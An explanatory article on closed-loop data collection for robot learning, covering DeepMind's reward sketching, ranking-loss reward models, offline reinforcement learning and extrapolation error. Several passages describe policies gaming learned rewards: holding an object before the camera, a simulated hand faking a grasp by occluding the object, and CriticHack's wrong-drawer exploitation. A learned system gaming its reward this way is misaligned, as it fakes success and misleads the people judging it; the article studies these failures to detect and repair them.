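# Closed-loop data collection and learned rewards in robot learning

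## The collection cycle and the ideas it rests on

In closed-loop data collection, a robot's own attempts at a task become training data for the next version of its policy, the program that controls it. A policy, now almost always a neural network, takes in camera images and sensor readings, sometimes with a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. Because a half-trained robot fails often, each attempt must be scored, and in many systems a second network trained on human judgements does much of the scoring. DeepMind built an early version of the whole cycle in 2019. By 2026, several groups were running it on fleets, which are groups of robots that share one policy and pool their recordings.

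### One turn of the cycle

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes the DeepMind system. A robot arm stands over a 35-centimetre-square basket holding a red, a green and a blue object. The task is to put the green object on the red one.

First, a person performs the stacking task several times by controlling the arm remotely (teleoperation) with a six-axis mouse or a virtual-reality controller. Each recorded attempt is an episode, and an episode with a person at the controls is a demonstration. Episodes last up to 20 seconds. The system records the camera and joint readings together with the movement command ten times a second, so a full-length episode contains 200 pairs of observation and action. In about 15% of the demonstrations, the person did not complete the task.

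Next, people go through some of the episodes and mark how far the task has progressed at each moment, a technique called reward sketching. A network trained on those marks, the reward model, scores everything else in the archive, including episodes from other tasks. A computer then trains a policy on the scored archive, without running the arm. The team runs the new policy on the arm and adds these attempts, called rollouts, to the archive. A person can take over partway through a rollout to correct the robot, which is called an intervention.

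Early rollouts tend to expose faults in the reward model. The policy drifts into useless behaviour that the reward model rates highly, so a person annotates those episodes, and the team retrains the reward model and then the policy. Cabi and colleagues typically repeated this cycle two or three times per task before the reward model was good enough. They occasionally selected one policy for careful testing.

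### Why robot data is scarce

Language models could train on text from the internet. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens of existing text and that robotics has no comparable stock of data. People have to produce robot data on physical machines, which run no faster than real time.

The public supply of robot recordings is small. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 20,000 hours on a generous count. DROID, a widely used dataset, has 350 hours, which took 50 collectors twelve months to record. In June 2026, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) released 3,553 hours covering 195 tasks. In November, *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) released 5,025 hours from a fleet of 56 Toyota robots at eight sites. The fleet had recorded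 80,809 hours, but the team trained on 15,952, about a fifth, after choosing tasks and discarding faulty recordings.

Most of the expense is labour. Fernando Flores, a teleoperator in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Much of an operator's day produces no data, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) gives 36 to 65 seconds of operator time for each episode of 11 to 28 seconds. It estimates the labour for one usable hour in North America at about $290, with a range of $190 to $520, excluding the robot and the room. This estimate is rough, because an AI model calculated it, partly from a vendor's numbers, and the paper uses it to promote a cheaper, simulated alternative. For China, the paper has an actual quote of about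 $117 an hour with everything included.

It is doubtful whether anyone can make money at Chinese prices. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 newsletter analysis, draws on press visits to a data factory run by the robot maker AgiBot, where every robot has at least one operator. A busy station there produced about 36 minutes of data a day, but the average across the whole building was nearer 7 minutes per robot. At those rates, labour and robot depreciation come to roughly 740–890 yuan per hour of data at the busy station and 3,990–4,800 at the average one, while the data sells for 500–1,000. The higher estimate assumes that the factory's reported total of clips is complete, and it would fall if AgiBot holds more data.

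One way around the problem is to collect data without a robot. According to *GEN-1* (2026), the robotics company Generalist trained its model on half a million hours of data from wearable devices on people, and then needed only about one hour of robot data per task. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours recorded without a robot, compared with 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes. Ma and colleagues compared the two sources at 5,000 hours each, and the model that started from first-person human video did better on real robots, especially with unfamiliar objects and tasks.

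So the data shortage is easing for the first, general stage of training. All three groups still finished training with robot data, though. Rollouts record the mistakes that a particular policy makes on a particular robot, which human video cannot contain. They take as long to collect as demonstrations, but nobody has to steer the robot the whole time.

### Imitation and its two limits

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to copy demonstrations. The network receives the observation from one moment of a demonstration and predicts the action. Training compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The procedure doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so whoever assembles the data has to do that beforehand. Takanami and colleagues record success or failure for every step of a task, and only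 2,484 of the four million episodes in their training set carry a failure label.

Cloning has trouble once the robot leaves the situations it was shown. A small error puts the gripper somewhere no demonstrator ever had it, the next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. If a policy goes wrong on average once in a thousand steps and never recovers, it spends an average of about 19 steps off course in a 200-step episode. In a 400-step episode the average is about 71, nearly four times as many. A policy that recovered after a single step would average 0.2 steps off course in the shorter episode and 0.4 in the longer one.

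*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no imitation method avoids this growth with the square of the task's length if the learner does not know beforehand how each action changes the situation. The problem may be worse for robots, since a joint angle can be off by any amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with task length even when the physical system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away when left alone. This happens because of feedback between the physics and an imperfect policy. These are worst cases, and the 2025 paper finds that demonstrations covering a wide enough spread of situations avoid this exponential growth.

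The standard remedy, DAgger (short for data aggregation), is already a closed loop. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, one runs the learned policy, asks an expert for the correct action in the situations the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. This works when the robot can recover from its mistakes, but it can't undo dropping a glass. In the worst-case setting of the 2020 theory, querying the expert gives no advantage. DAgger also needs the expert again in every round.

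The other limit is the demonstrator's own performance. A policy that clones a person perfectly has the same success rate and speed as that person, and teleoperators are slow. Generalist attributes this to the lack of force feedback, the delay and the poor view. Its GEN-1 model folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. The company says GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, partly because it learns from experience, but the effect of that learning is hard to judge because Generalist changed several other things at the same time. Cabi and colleagues also trained policies that outperformed their human operators on some tasks. Training a policy to outperform its demonstrator requires some measure of what counts as better.

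### Reward, return, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning that measure is the reward, a number for each time step. The return is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the average return when the robot starts in situation s and follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the average return when the robot takes action a in s and then follows its policy. The advantage is the difference between the two, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

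For example, the stacking task could give a reward of 1 when the green object comes to rest on the red one and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. The arm has picked up the green object crookedly. The policy lowers it straight away three times out of four. This works half the time, so Q for lowering is 0.5. Otherwise, the policy puts the object down and grips it again, which works 90% of the time, so Q for regripping is 0.9. The value of the situation is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. Subtracting this value from each Q gives lowering an advantage of −0.1 and regripping an advantage of +0.3.

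A policy cloned from this behaviour would still lower the object three times out of four. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards regripping, and a policy that always regripped would raise the value of the situation to 0.9 without any new demonstrations. Discounting also favours faster success. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a success five seconds away is worth 0.61 now, and one ten seconds away is worth 0.37.

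Nobody can run a hundred trials from every situation, so a network has to estimate these averages. One common rule, temporal-difference learning, trains the network to make Q(s, a) equal the reward just received plus γ times its own estimate of the value of the situation that follows. A success at the end of an episode then gradually raises the estimates for earlier steps, but errors in later estimates also spread to earlier ones.

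An average also leaves out how much returns vary. A slow but certain success with a discounted return of 0.6 has the same value as a risky attempt with a 60% chance of a return of 1 and a 40% chance of 0. A distributional value function distinguishes the two by predicting the probability of each possible return, typically grouped into a fixed set of ranges. Cabi and colleagues trained their policies with one, partly because the method had done well on stored data from Atari games.

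### Labels, reward models and value functions

People often confuse three kinds of score here, partly because all of them can be numbers between 0 and 1. The earlier example of the arm holding the green object crookedly shows how they differ, if we assume that this episode ended well.

An outcome label is a person's verdict on the whole episode, in this case "success". It says nothing about the crooked grip.

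A reward model predicts human judgements of what the cameras show. A success classifier only detects whether the task is complete, so it should give a score near 0 while the object is still in the air. A model of progress might give 0.7 at the same moment.

The value function's output of 0.6 is a forecast for one policy. Once that policy learns to regrip, the correct value rises to 0.9, even though the image, label and reward stay the same. A reward model can therefore be reused over many collection cycles, while a value function goes out of date whenever the policy changes.

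Reward models and value functions also fail in different ways. A policy trained on a flawed reward model can learn to do the wrong thing very well, as Cabi and colleagues found in their early cycles. A flawed value function can favour the wrong action even when the reward is correct, because its estimate of what happens next is wrong.

### Learning with the robot off or on

Cabi and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which they called by its older name, batch reinforcement learning. The policy learns from stored episodes, and the robot does not move during training. This reduces wear on the hardware and lets researchers try many methods on the same archive. Its weakness is that the network may overestimate the value of an action that hardly appears in the archive, and the robot does not try the action during training to reveal the error. In online reinforcement learning, the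 policy changes while the robot is collecting data, so the robot soon tries the actions the policy wrongly prefers and the errors can be corrected, but this requires running an unfinished policy on real equipment.

A closed cycle can use offline training. The DeepMind system trained offline in every round and collected new rollouts in between, so the correction from new data came one round late.

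### The policies inside the newer systems

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are networks trained on images and text and then trained further to output robot movements. The VLA that Allshire and colleagues built joins a vision-language model of four billion parameters to a much smaller action network. It takes three camera images, the joint positions and an instruction, and produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions output together. Each chunk has 30 steps and covers one second of movement. Chunks reduce compounding error, but the reason is in dispute. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances to go wrong, but *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that, in smooth and predictable systems, a policy that decides at every step from slightly old observations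 gets the same benefit.

Many VLAs use flow matching to produce the chunk. If half the demonstrators go round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average action steers the robot into it. Flow matching avoids this by starting from random noise, and different noise can lead to the left-hand or right-hand route. Training mixes a recorded chunk a with random noise ε, as (1 − τ)ε + τa for a random τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the chunk, a − ε. On the robot, it starts from pure noise and moves along the predicted direction in a few small steps, ten in the tests by Allshire and colleagues, to produce a usable chunk. The drawback for reinforcement learning is that the network doesn't readily give the probability of a chunk, which many standard methods for improving a policy need.

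## DeepMind's reward sketching, 2019: from drawn curves to a reward model

Before 2019, the stages of the collection cycle existed mostly in separate projects. Google's QT-Opt gathered more than 580,000 grasps on seven robots, but it learned only to grasp, a task that suits a hand-written reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained reward models on human judgements, but only for simulated robots and video games. Cabi and colleagues combined these stages on one real robot arm. Few groups would collect their labels the same way today, but the difficulties the DeepMind team met remain. People disagree about numerical ratings, and policies exploit errors in a learned reward.

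The team needed human judgements because a rule for stacking is hard to write. A program that rewards stacking has to know where the objects are, and the robot has only camera images. An earlier stacking project solved this by putting QR codes on a fixed set of cubes, but that would not help with the arbitrary shapes in DeepMind's basket, let alone a crumpled cloth. Even in simulation, where a program can read every position directly, a good rule takes work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that two hours spent on a reward formula for a backflip produced a less elegant flip than under an hour of human feedback did.

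### Drawing the curve

To label an episode, an annotator drags a cursor back and forth through the video (scrubbing) and draws a curve below the video. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, shows how much progress towards the task the annotator sees at that moment. A green band at the top of the graph marks success, and the curve should enter it only while the task is complete. For stacking, the curve might stay near 0 while the gripper moves around, climb as it picks up the green object, fall if the object slips, and reach the band when the object rests on the red one.

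Each sketch is specific to both an episode and a task. A recording of someone lifting the green object is a full success at lifting but only partial progress at stacking, so it can have a different curve for each task. This let the team use episodes from other tasks as examples of failure, while demonstrations of the new task supplied most of the successes.

Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting the green object, 1,201 for stacking and 585 for lifting a cloth. If each ran for the full 20 seconds, these 2,680 episodes would total about 15 hours, from an archive of over 400 hours. Cabi and colleagues say that one person can label hundreds of frames a minute. At 200 frames a minute, sketching all 2,680 episodes would have taken about 45 hours.

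That speed depends on the length of the clip. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used the same technique for a game in which an agent collects apples, and got about 25,000 values from 10 hours of sketching, or roughly 40 a minute. Their clips had 50 frames, which is less than a second of play. The pace was probably slower because the contractors spent much of their time working out what was going on, which Christiano and colleagues also saw with very short clips.

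### Learning the order instead of the number

The annotators agreed closely on which of two moments in an episode was better, but often differed in the overall scale of their curves. Cabi and colleagues therefore decided against regression, the obvious way to train a reward model on these curves. Regression would adjust the network until its output for each frame matched the height of the curve.

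For example, one annotator might draw the approach, the grasp and the lift at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while another draws them at 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6. A network trained by regression then has two targets for the same grasp, 0.5 and 0.35, and can at best predict a value between them. Yet both annotators rank the three moments in the same order.

Other studies have also found that people score inconsistently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated attempts at simulated tasks and often gave different ratings to attempts with about the same true reward. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. Regression can still work when the scoring is more tightly controlled. Rahtz and colleagues trained directly on the heights of their curves, but one contractor drew all the sketches in each round,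 and the instructions tied the height to the distance from the nearest apple.

So the DeepMind reward model learns from pairs of frames within an episode. Write s for the height of the sketch and r for the model's prediction, and let a be the frame with the higher sketch and b the one with the lower. The ranking loss is

L_rank = max(0, r(b) − r(a) + 0.1), if s(a) − s(b) > 0.2.

This is a hinge loss, a penalty that falls linearly and stays at zero once a condition is met by some margin. Here, the predicted reward for the better frame must exceed the prediction for the other by at least 0.1. The loss excludes pairs whose sketched values differ by 0.2 or less, since a gap that small may come from an unsteady hand.

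Order alone cannot tell the model whether the robot has finished, because a failed episode has a best moment too. A success loss on individual frames supplies this:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)), if s(x) > 0.85

L_success = max(0, r(x) − 0.7), if s(x) < 0.85.

The model must score successful frames at 0.9 or more and all others at 0.7 or less. The total loss is L_rank + 10 × L_success.

Suppose frame a has a sketched value of 0.9 and frame b has 0.3, and a half-trained model predicts 0.60 and 0.55. The sketches differ by 0.6, so the ranking loss applies. The model ranks the frames correctly, but its predictions differ by only 0.05, which is less than the margin of 0.1, so the ranking loss is 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.05. Frame a is a success, so it also has a success loss of 0.9 − 0.60 = 0.3. The prediction for frame b is already below 0.7, so it adds no further loss. With the success loss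 weighted by 10, the total is 0.05 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.05, almost all of it from the success loss. Raising only the prediction for a to 0.9 would remove both losses.

The weight of 10 shows that the team cared most about recognizing success. Scores below the success level have little fixed meaning, and the model may score a grasp at 0.3 or 0.5 as long as the order holds. Only the success band in the loss ties one episode's scores to another's.

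Rewarding progress also lets the policy collect reward by staying close to the goal. Rahtz and colleagues realised that an agent rewarded for being near an apple would do best to walk up to it and stop. They added a hand-written rule that gives a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward is high and then suddenly drops, as it does when the agent eats the apple and it disappears. Stacking is less prone to this problem because a finished stack earns the highest score at every remaining step.

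### Delusions and how to repair them

Early rollouts exposed mistaken high scores, which Cabi and colleagues call "delusions". These errors arose because the first sketches covered only a small part of what the arm could do. In the first round, people annotated randomly chosen demonstrations, so the network learned mostly from competent operators. If the green object hid the red one from the front camera in those videos only when the stack was complete, the network could treat a hidden red object as a sign of success. A policy could then earn the top score by holding the green object in front of the lens.

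To repair a delusion, an annotator takes some of the episodes that show it and draws the correct reward curve for each. If the robot makes no progress, the curve is flat and low. A flat curve produces no ranking loss, because no two of its frames differ by more than 0.2. The correction during retraining therefore comes entirely from the success loss, which pushes down any prediction above 0.7.

After the first round, annotators mostly sketched rewards for the policies' own episodes. Over three rounds, the stacking policy went from dropping the green block to placing it, but each round also added training episodes, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the better reward.

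The best-known case similar to these delusions comes from the 2017 preference experiments, in which people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one where it was closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such surprises, attributes this to the single viewpoint from which people judged the robot.

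The false grasp closely resembles a DeepMind delusion, but the error came from the labels rather than the network. In a delusion, the person can see that the robot has failed, so more labels help correct the network. People mislabeled the false grasp, so collecting more of their labels would have reinforced the network's mistake. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Sketching has the same weakness, because an annotator who can't see whether the gripper has closed on the object will draw the wrong curve. The DeepMind arm at least had three cameras around the basket and three on the wrist, so the recordings included other views of an unclear grasp.

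Finding delusions by running the robot is slow, and with some machines it would be dangerous, so Rahtz and colleagues searched for them in advance. They first trained a network on 160 person-hours of exploration to predict the next images of the game from the agent's actions. With this learned simulator, they could compute action sequences that would make the reward model's prediction as high or as low as possible. A contractor sketched rewards for 200 of these simulated clips, and the team retrained the reward model on them before the agent acted in the real game. In a version of the game with cliff edges, the whole method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much of this reduction came from the search for delusions, because practising in a simulator avoids most accidents anyway.

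### Why held-out sketches miss the errors

Cabi and colleagues set aside about a tenth of their sketched episodes to check the reward model. This check did not reveal the model's delusions before a policy exposed them.

For stacking, a tenth is about 120 episodes, or up to 24,000 frames. If the model mistakes one frame in a thousand for a success, the check finds about 24 bad frames, possibly all from the same episode, and the 0.1% error rate looks excellent. But a policy that learns to reach the situation shown in those frames and stay there may spend half of every episode in it, and the model is then wrong about half the time. If that situation never occurred in the archive, the check doesn't detect the error.

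A larger held-out set of the same kind would help only a little, because its frames come from the same behaviour as the training frames. Policy training, by contrast, searches for high scores and also finds ones that are high by mistake. If the model instead scores a good situation too low, the policy avoids it, so new rollouts are unlikely to reveal the error.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of feedback matters. In one version of their experiment, a simulated judge gave all its feedback at the start of training, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies never ended. The judge's labels were all correct, but they came from a beginner's play and didn't cover the situations the agent reached later.

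Much newer reward models have the same problem in a form that is harder to notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model. Robometer looked reliable beforehand. Given one successful and one failed attempt at random, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts in which little happened, and those are easy to score. About 17% of the failures opened the wrong drawer, and against these Robometer picked out the success only 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups:

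0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

Training against this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by a statistically negligible 1.6 points. On a real arm, training on Robometer also increased wrong-drawer failures, from 8% of trials to 24%.

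Luo and colleagues explain this with a rule. If training pushes the policy only gently towards higher reward, a type of outcome becomes more common when its average score is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 and all attempts averaged 0.32, so wrong-drawer attempts became more common, even though successes scored slightly higher. The rule can be checked before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times, having someone label the outcomes, and comparing the average scores. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of them after training.

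This matters for DeepMind's method, which relied on a person noticing the delusion. A person can easily spot an arm waving an object at the camera, but could mistake it for progress if the arm completes the task more often each round while also making a particular kind of mistake more often. There is also no good way yet to tell how many rounds of repair are enough. For language models, researchers have measured how far a model can be optimized against a reward model before its performance on the real objective drops, but *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, describes that question as largely undeveloped in robotics. It suggests also scoring each new policy with a panel of other reward models. A policy that has only learned to score well on the reward model it was trained with should score badly on the others.

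### Sketches or comparisons

The main alternative in 2019 was the method of Christiano and colleagues. A person sees two clips of one to two seconds each and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that it's impossible to tell. The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and the sum over a clip, R, determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

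If the first clip's rewards add up to 1 more than the second's, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit people's answers. Chess ratings use the same formula to convert the difference between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other. The model also includes a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

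Each pairwise comparison took people three to five seconds and gave about one bit of information. A sketched curve that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 200 frames orders nearly 13,000 pairs of frames whose values differ by more than 0.2. Collecting those pairs through individual comparisons would take roughly 11 to 18 hours. This exaggerates the advantage of sketching, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and most of the pairs are redundant. Even so, Rahtz and colleagues chose sketching because it was one of the feedback methods that conveyed the most information in a given time. Cabi and colleagues did not test sketching against pairwise comparisons. In the variants they tested, they removed parts of the archive or simplified the value function but kept the sketches.

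A sketch also records whether the robot succeeded. A comparison only ranks clips, so Christiano and colleagues had to set the average and spread of the rewards.

Comparisons work better than sketches for tasks with no end point. Cabi and colleagues say that cyclic tasks, such as walking, and tasks in which speed matters are hard to sketch. Walking has no end point, so there is no progress to draw. Speed is hard to capture partly because of how the reward model is trained. Sketches of a slow episode and a fast one that pass through the same stages rank those stages in the same order, and a reward model that scores one moment at a time can't measure how steeply the curve rose. The two-second clips used in comparisons do show movement. With comparisons, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and another robot to run on one leg, each with less than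 an hour of feedback.

A person can also compare different episodes, for example by saying that the stack in one video is neater than the stack in another. The ranking loss only compares frames from the same episode.

The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) calls this an assumption, although the annotators at DeepMind and OpenAI did find comparisons easier. Even easy comparisons may be a poor use of a person's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave people 21 minutes with a standard pairwise tool and 21 minutes with a tool for comparing groups of behaviours. Policies trained on the group comparisons earned 61% more reward on average and were better in seven of ten sessions, but with so few sessions the size of the gain is uncertain.

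*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a progress curve, but people don't have to draw it. Annotators mark where each step of a task ends and flag stretches where the robot is clumsy or loses progress, and a program turns these marks into a curve. If the robot drops a screw, the curve falls back to its value at the start of that step, which preserves the credit for earlier steps. Because annotators don't choose numbers, differences in their personal scales don't affect the curve.

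In a test with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, while giving progress scores directly took 2.6. Reviewers accepted 90% of the marked recordings without changes and 76% of the scored ones. Acceptance meant that the annotator had followed the instructions, which is easier with marking because its instructions ask for less. The test did not include freehand curves like DeepMind's. Marking also needs a list of steps in a fixed order, so, like sketching, it is poorly suited to walking.

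## Training DeepMind's policies from the relabelled archive

Once the DeepMind team had a working reward model, it trained a stacking policy without moving the arm, using an archive in which most episodes came from other tasks or from no task at all. This mixture mattered more than anything else the team tested. When the same algorithm learned from stacking episodes alone, the policy almost never succeeded.

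### NeverEnding Storage

Cabi and colleagues kept everything the robot recorded in one repository, called NeverEnding Storage, regardless of the episode's purpose or quality. A database stores facts about each episode, such as the date and the policy in control, along with written labels and any reward sketches. Researchers can query it to find, for example, all the rollouts of one stacking policy.

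The team trained the lifting and stacking policies on 37,900 episodes with red, green and blue objects, about 193 hours of data. About 56 hours came from work on stacking and 41 from work on lifting. Another 71 hours came from a script called the random watcher, which sends the gripper to random places and opens and closes it at random times. The gripper mostly moves through empty air but occasionally pushes or picks up an object. In about 6,200 episodes a person controlled the robot, usually by taking over from a policy for part of the episode. Only about 600 were full demonstrations of lifting or stacking. These categories overlap, and the archive also includes episodes from other tasks. For cloth lifting, the team used a second collection of 191 hours with a soft ball, a rope and a cloth.

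To start a new task, the team relabels the archive by running that task's reward model over every frame and using the score as the frame's reward. People had sketched 1,201 episodes for stacking, about 3% of the collection, and the reward model scored the rest, so the human effort per task stays the same as the archive grows. Most of the new scores are low, since a random movement through empty air does not help build a stack, but low scores are still useful because the value function learns from them which movements make no progress.

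### Why untried actions look good

A policy that copied this archive would mostly reproduce failures and random motion. To do better, a policy has to choose actions that differ from the recorded ones, so training has to estimate how those actions would have turned out. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes such estimates as answers to "what if" questions and puts these questions at the core of the problem.

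The Q-function's answers tend to be too optimistic. Take the earlier example of the arm holding the green object crookedly, with a reward of 1 for a finished stack. The archive contains many cases of lowering the object straight away, which works 50% of the time, and of regripping it, which works 90% of the time. Suppose there are also ten movements that the archive doesn't contain, each of which would work 50% of the time. The network has to guess their Q-values from similar movements. Its guesses are right on average, but they scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of ten such guesses is, on average,

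0.5 + 1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.96.

That is above the 0.9 for regripping, so the policy will usually choose an untried movement and succeed half the time instead of nine times in ten. Temporal-difference learning also carries the 0.96 back to earlier moments, so the estimated value of a crooked grip becomes too high.

During offline training, the robot never tries the actions that the algorithm overvalues, so those estimates are not corrected. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned from the same data at the same time, but only one controlled the robot. The copy without control did much worse in every run. The copy in control could correct its mistakes because the data included their results.

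Fujimoto and colleagues also trained the algorithm on a million steps from an expert. It soon selected actions the expert had never taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. They therefore restricted the policy to actions resembling those in the data. Most later offline methods restrict the policy in a similar way or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, an approach known as pessimism.

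### An actor and a critic

DeepMind's training method had no such safeguard. It closely followed D4PG, a descendant of the algorithm that had failed in those experiments. D4PG trains two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a distributional Q-function.

In each training step, the computer draws a batch of short sequences from the archive. It trains the critic by temporal-difference learning, assuming that the robot continues with the actor's chosen action at the end of each sequence. It then adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. Both calculations can use the critic's estimates for actions that the archive doesn't contain, which introduces extrapolation error.

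Both networks are recurrent, so they carry a memory from one time step to the next. For lifting and stacking, they receive two small camera images and the arm's sensor readings. The team started them from scratch, without first cloning the demonstrations, and trained each policy for 400,000 steps.

A random batch from the archive would contain too little of the target task. The team therefore drew 75% of each batch from the whole archive and 25% from the target task's episodes. Stacking makes up about 29% of the recorded hours, so around 47% of a stacking batch came from stacking episodes:

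0.25 + 0.75 × 0.29 ≈ 0.47.

More than half of what the stacking policy learned from was still something else.

### What the policies could do

The team trained several policies in parallel, tried the most promising ones briefly on the arm, and then tested the final ones under three conditions. The normal condition used plain rectangular green blocks and large red objects near the centre of the basket. The hard condition used more varied green objects, with smaller red ones in different places. The unseen condition used large red objects and green objects that had never appeared in training. Each condition had ten fixed starting positions, and a person judged whether the robot succeeded.

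| Training | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Without random-watcher episodes | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Target task's episodes only | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Critic that predicts only the average return | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

The robot lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 attempts from random starting positions. An earlier project with different equipment had reached 64% for lifting blocks and 35% for stacking them.

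These policies were still less reliable than people, who completed the task in about 85% of the demonstrations in the archive. The claim that the policies could outperform their operators is about speed, and rests on examples such as a pair of filmed stacking episodes in which the policy finishes before the person.

Cabi and colleagues illustrate progress in stacking with typical episodes from three successive policies. The first, trained on about 82% of the eventual data, picked up the green block and dropped it. The second, trained on 94%, tried to place the block on the red one but failed. The third, trained on all the data, succeeded. If these percentages refer to the 193-hour collection, only about 12 hours of new recordings separated the last two policies. Those hours may have helped more than their number suggests, because rollouts record what happens when a policy takes an action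 that the critic overrated, and the critic can learn from that result in the next round.

### Why data from other tasks helped

Across all 60 lifting and stacking trials, the full method succeeded 35 times. It succeeded once when trained on only the target task's episodes and eight times with the simpler critic, and both drops are far too large to be chance. Without the random-watcher episodes it succeeded 28 times, a drop that could be chance with so few trials.

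Cabi and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the data was essential, which fits the account of extrapolation error. Demonstrations and rollouts of stacking cover a narrow range of movements, and the critic must extrapolate outside it. Episodes from other tasks cover many of the missing movements, usually with low scores, so fewer of the critic's errors go uncorrected. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness on Atari games. When all the data came from a single policy, algorithms that did not account for extrapolation error had unstable value estimates and performed poorly.

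Diversity isn't a complete explanation, though. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried a large dataset from a learner that made big random changes to its actions, and the value estimates were still unstable. That data all came from one learner on one task, whereas DeepMind's archive mixed people, scripts and many generations of policies. But the stacking episodes also came from several sources, and they weren't enough on their own.

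The amount of data may also have mattered. Training on lifting episodes alone removed almost four-fifths of the recordings. A fairer test would have compared 41 hours of lifting with 41 hours drawn from the whole archive, but the team did not report one. Some of the other episodes also contain parts of the target task, since a robot has to lift the green object before it can stack it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example from cooking, in which a robot that has made onion-and-meat soup and carrot-and-cucumber soup could probably learn to make onion-and-carrot soup without new data.

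The team's only online experiment needed no archive. Starting with 100 demonstrations, a robot learned to insert a USB key into a computer while a person kept correcting the reward model with about 65 more sketches. Averaged over three runs, its success rate passed 80% within eight hours. The task is only loosely comparable to stacking because it was much more confined, but the result is what one would expect if the other episodes in the archive had substituted for trials the robot could not run.

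### Using episodes nobody has labelled

Relabelling requires a reward model, and the 2019 version needed hundreds of sketched episodes per task. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues tried to reduce that number in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020). They used four simulated arm tasks, including stacking a banana and inserting an object, with about 8,000 stored episodes for each.

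In DeepMind's most economical method, the reward model learns from 16 to 47 successful episodes with a success or failure label on every frame. It also treats every frame of the unlabelled episodes as a failure, which is sometimes wrong because some of those episodes succeed. Still, the resulting policies came close to those trained with the simulator's true reward, and using eight times as many labelled episodes made little difference. Without the assumed failure labels, the results were much less consistent.

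With 200 to 300 successful episodes, nobody had to label individual frames. The reward model began with a crude rule that labels the early part of each successful episode as failure and the later part as success. The researchers then split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to relabel the other half. Repeating this several times produced policies about as good as those that relied on frame labels. Cloning the same successful episodes achieved only a third to two-thirds of the score achieved with the true reward.

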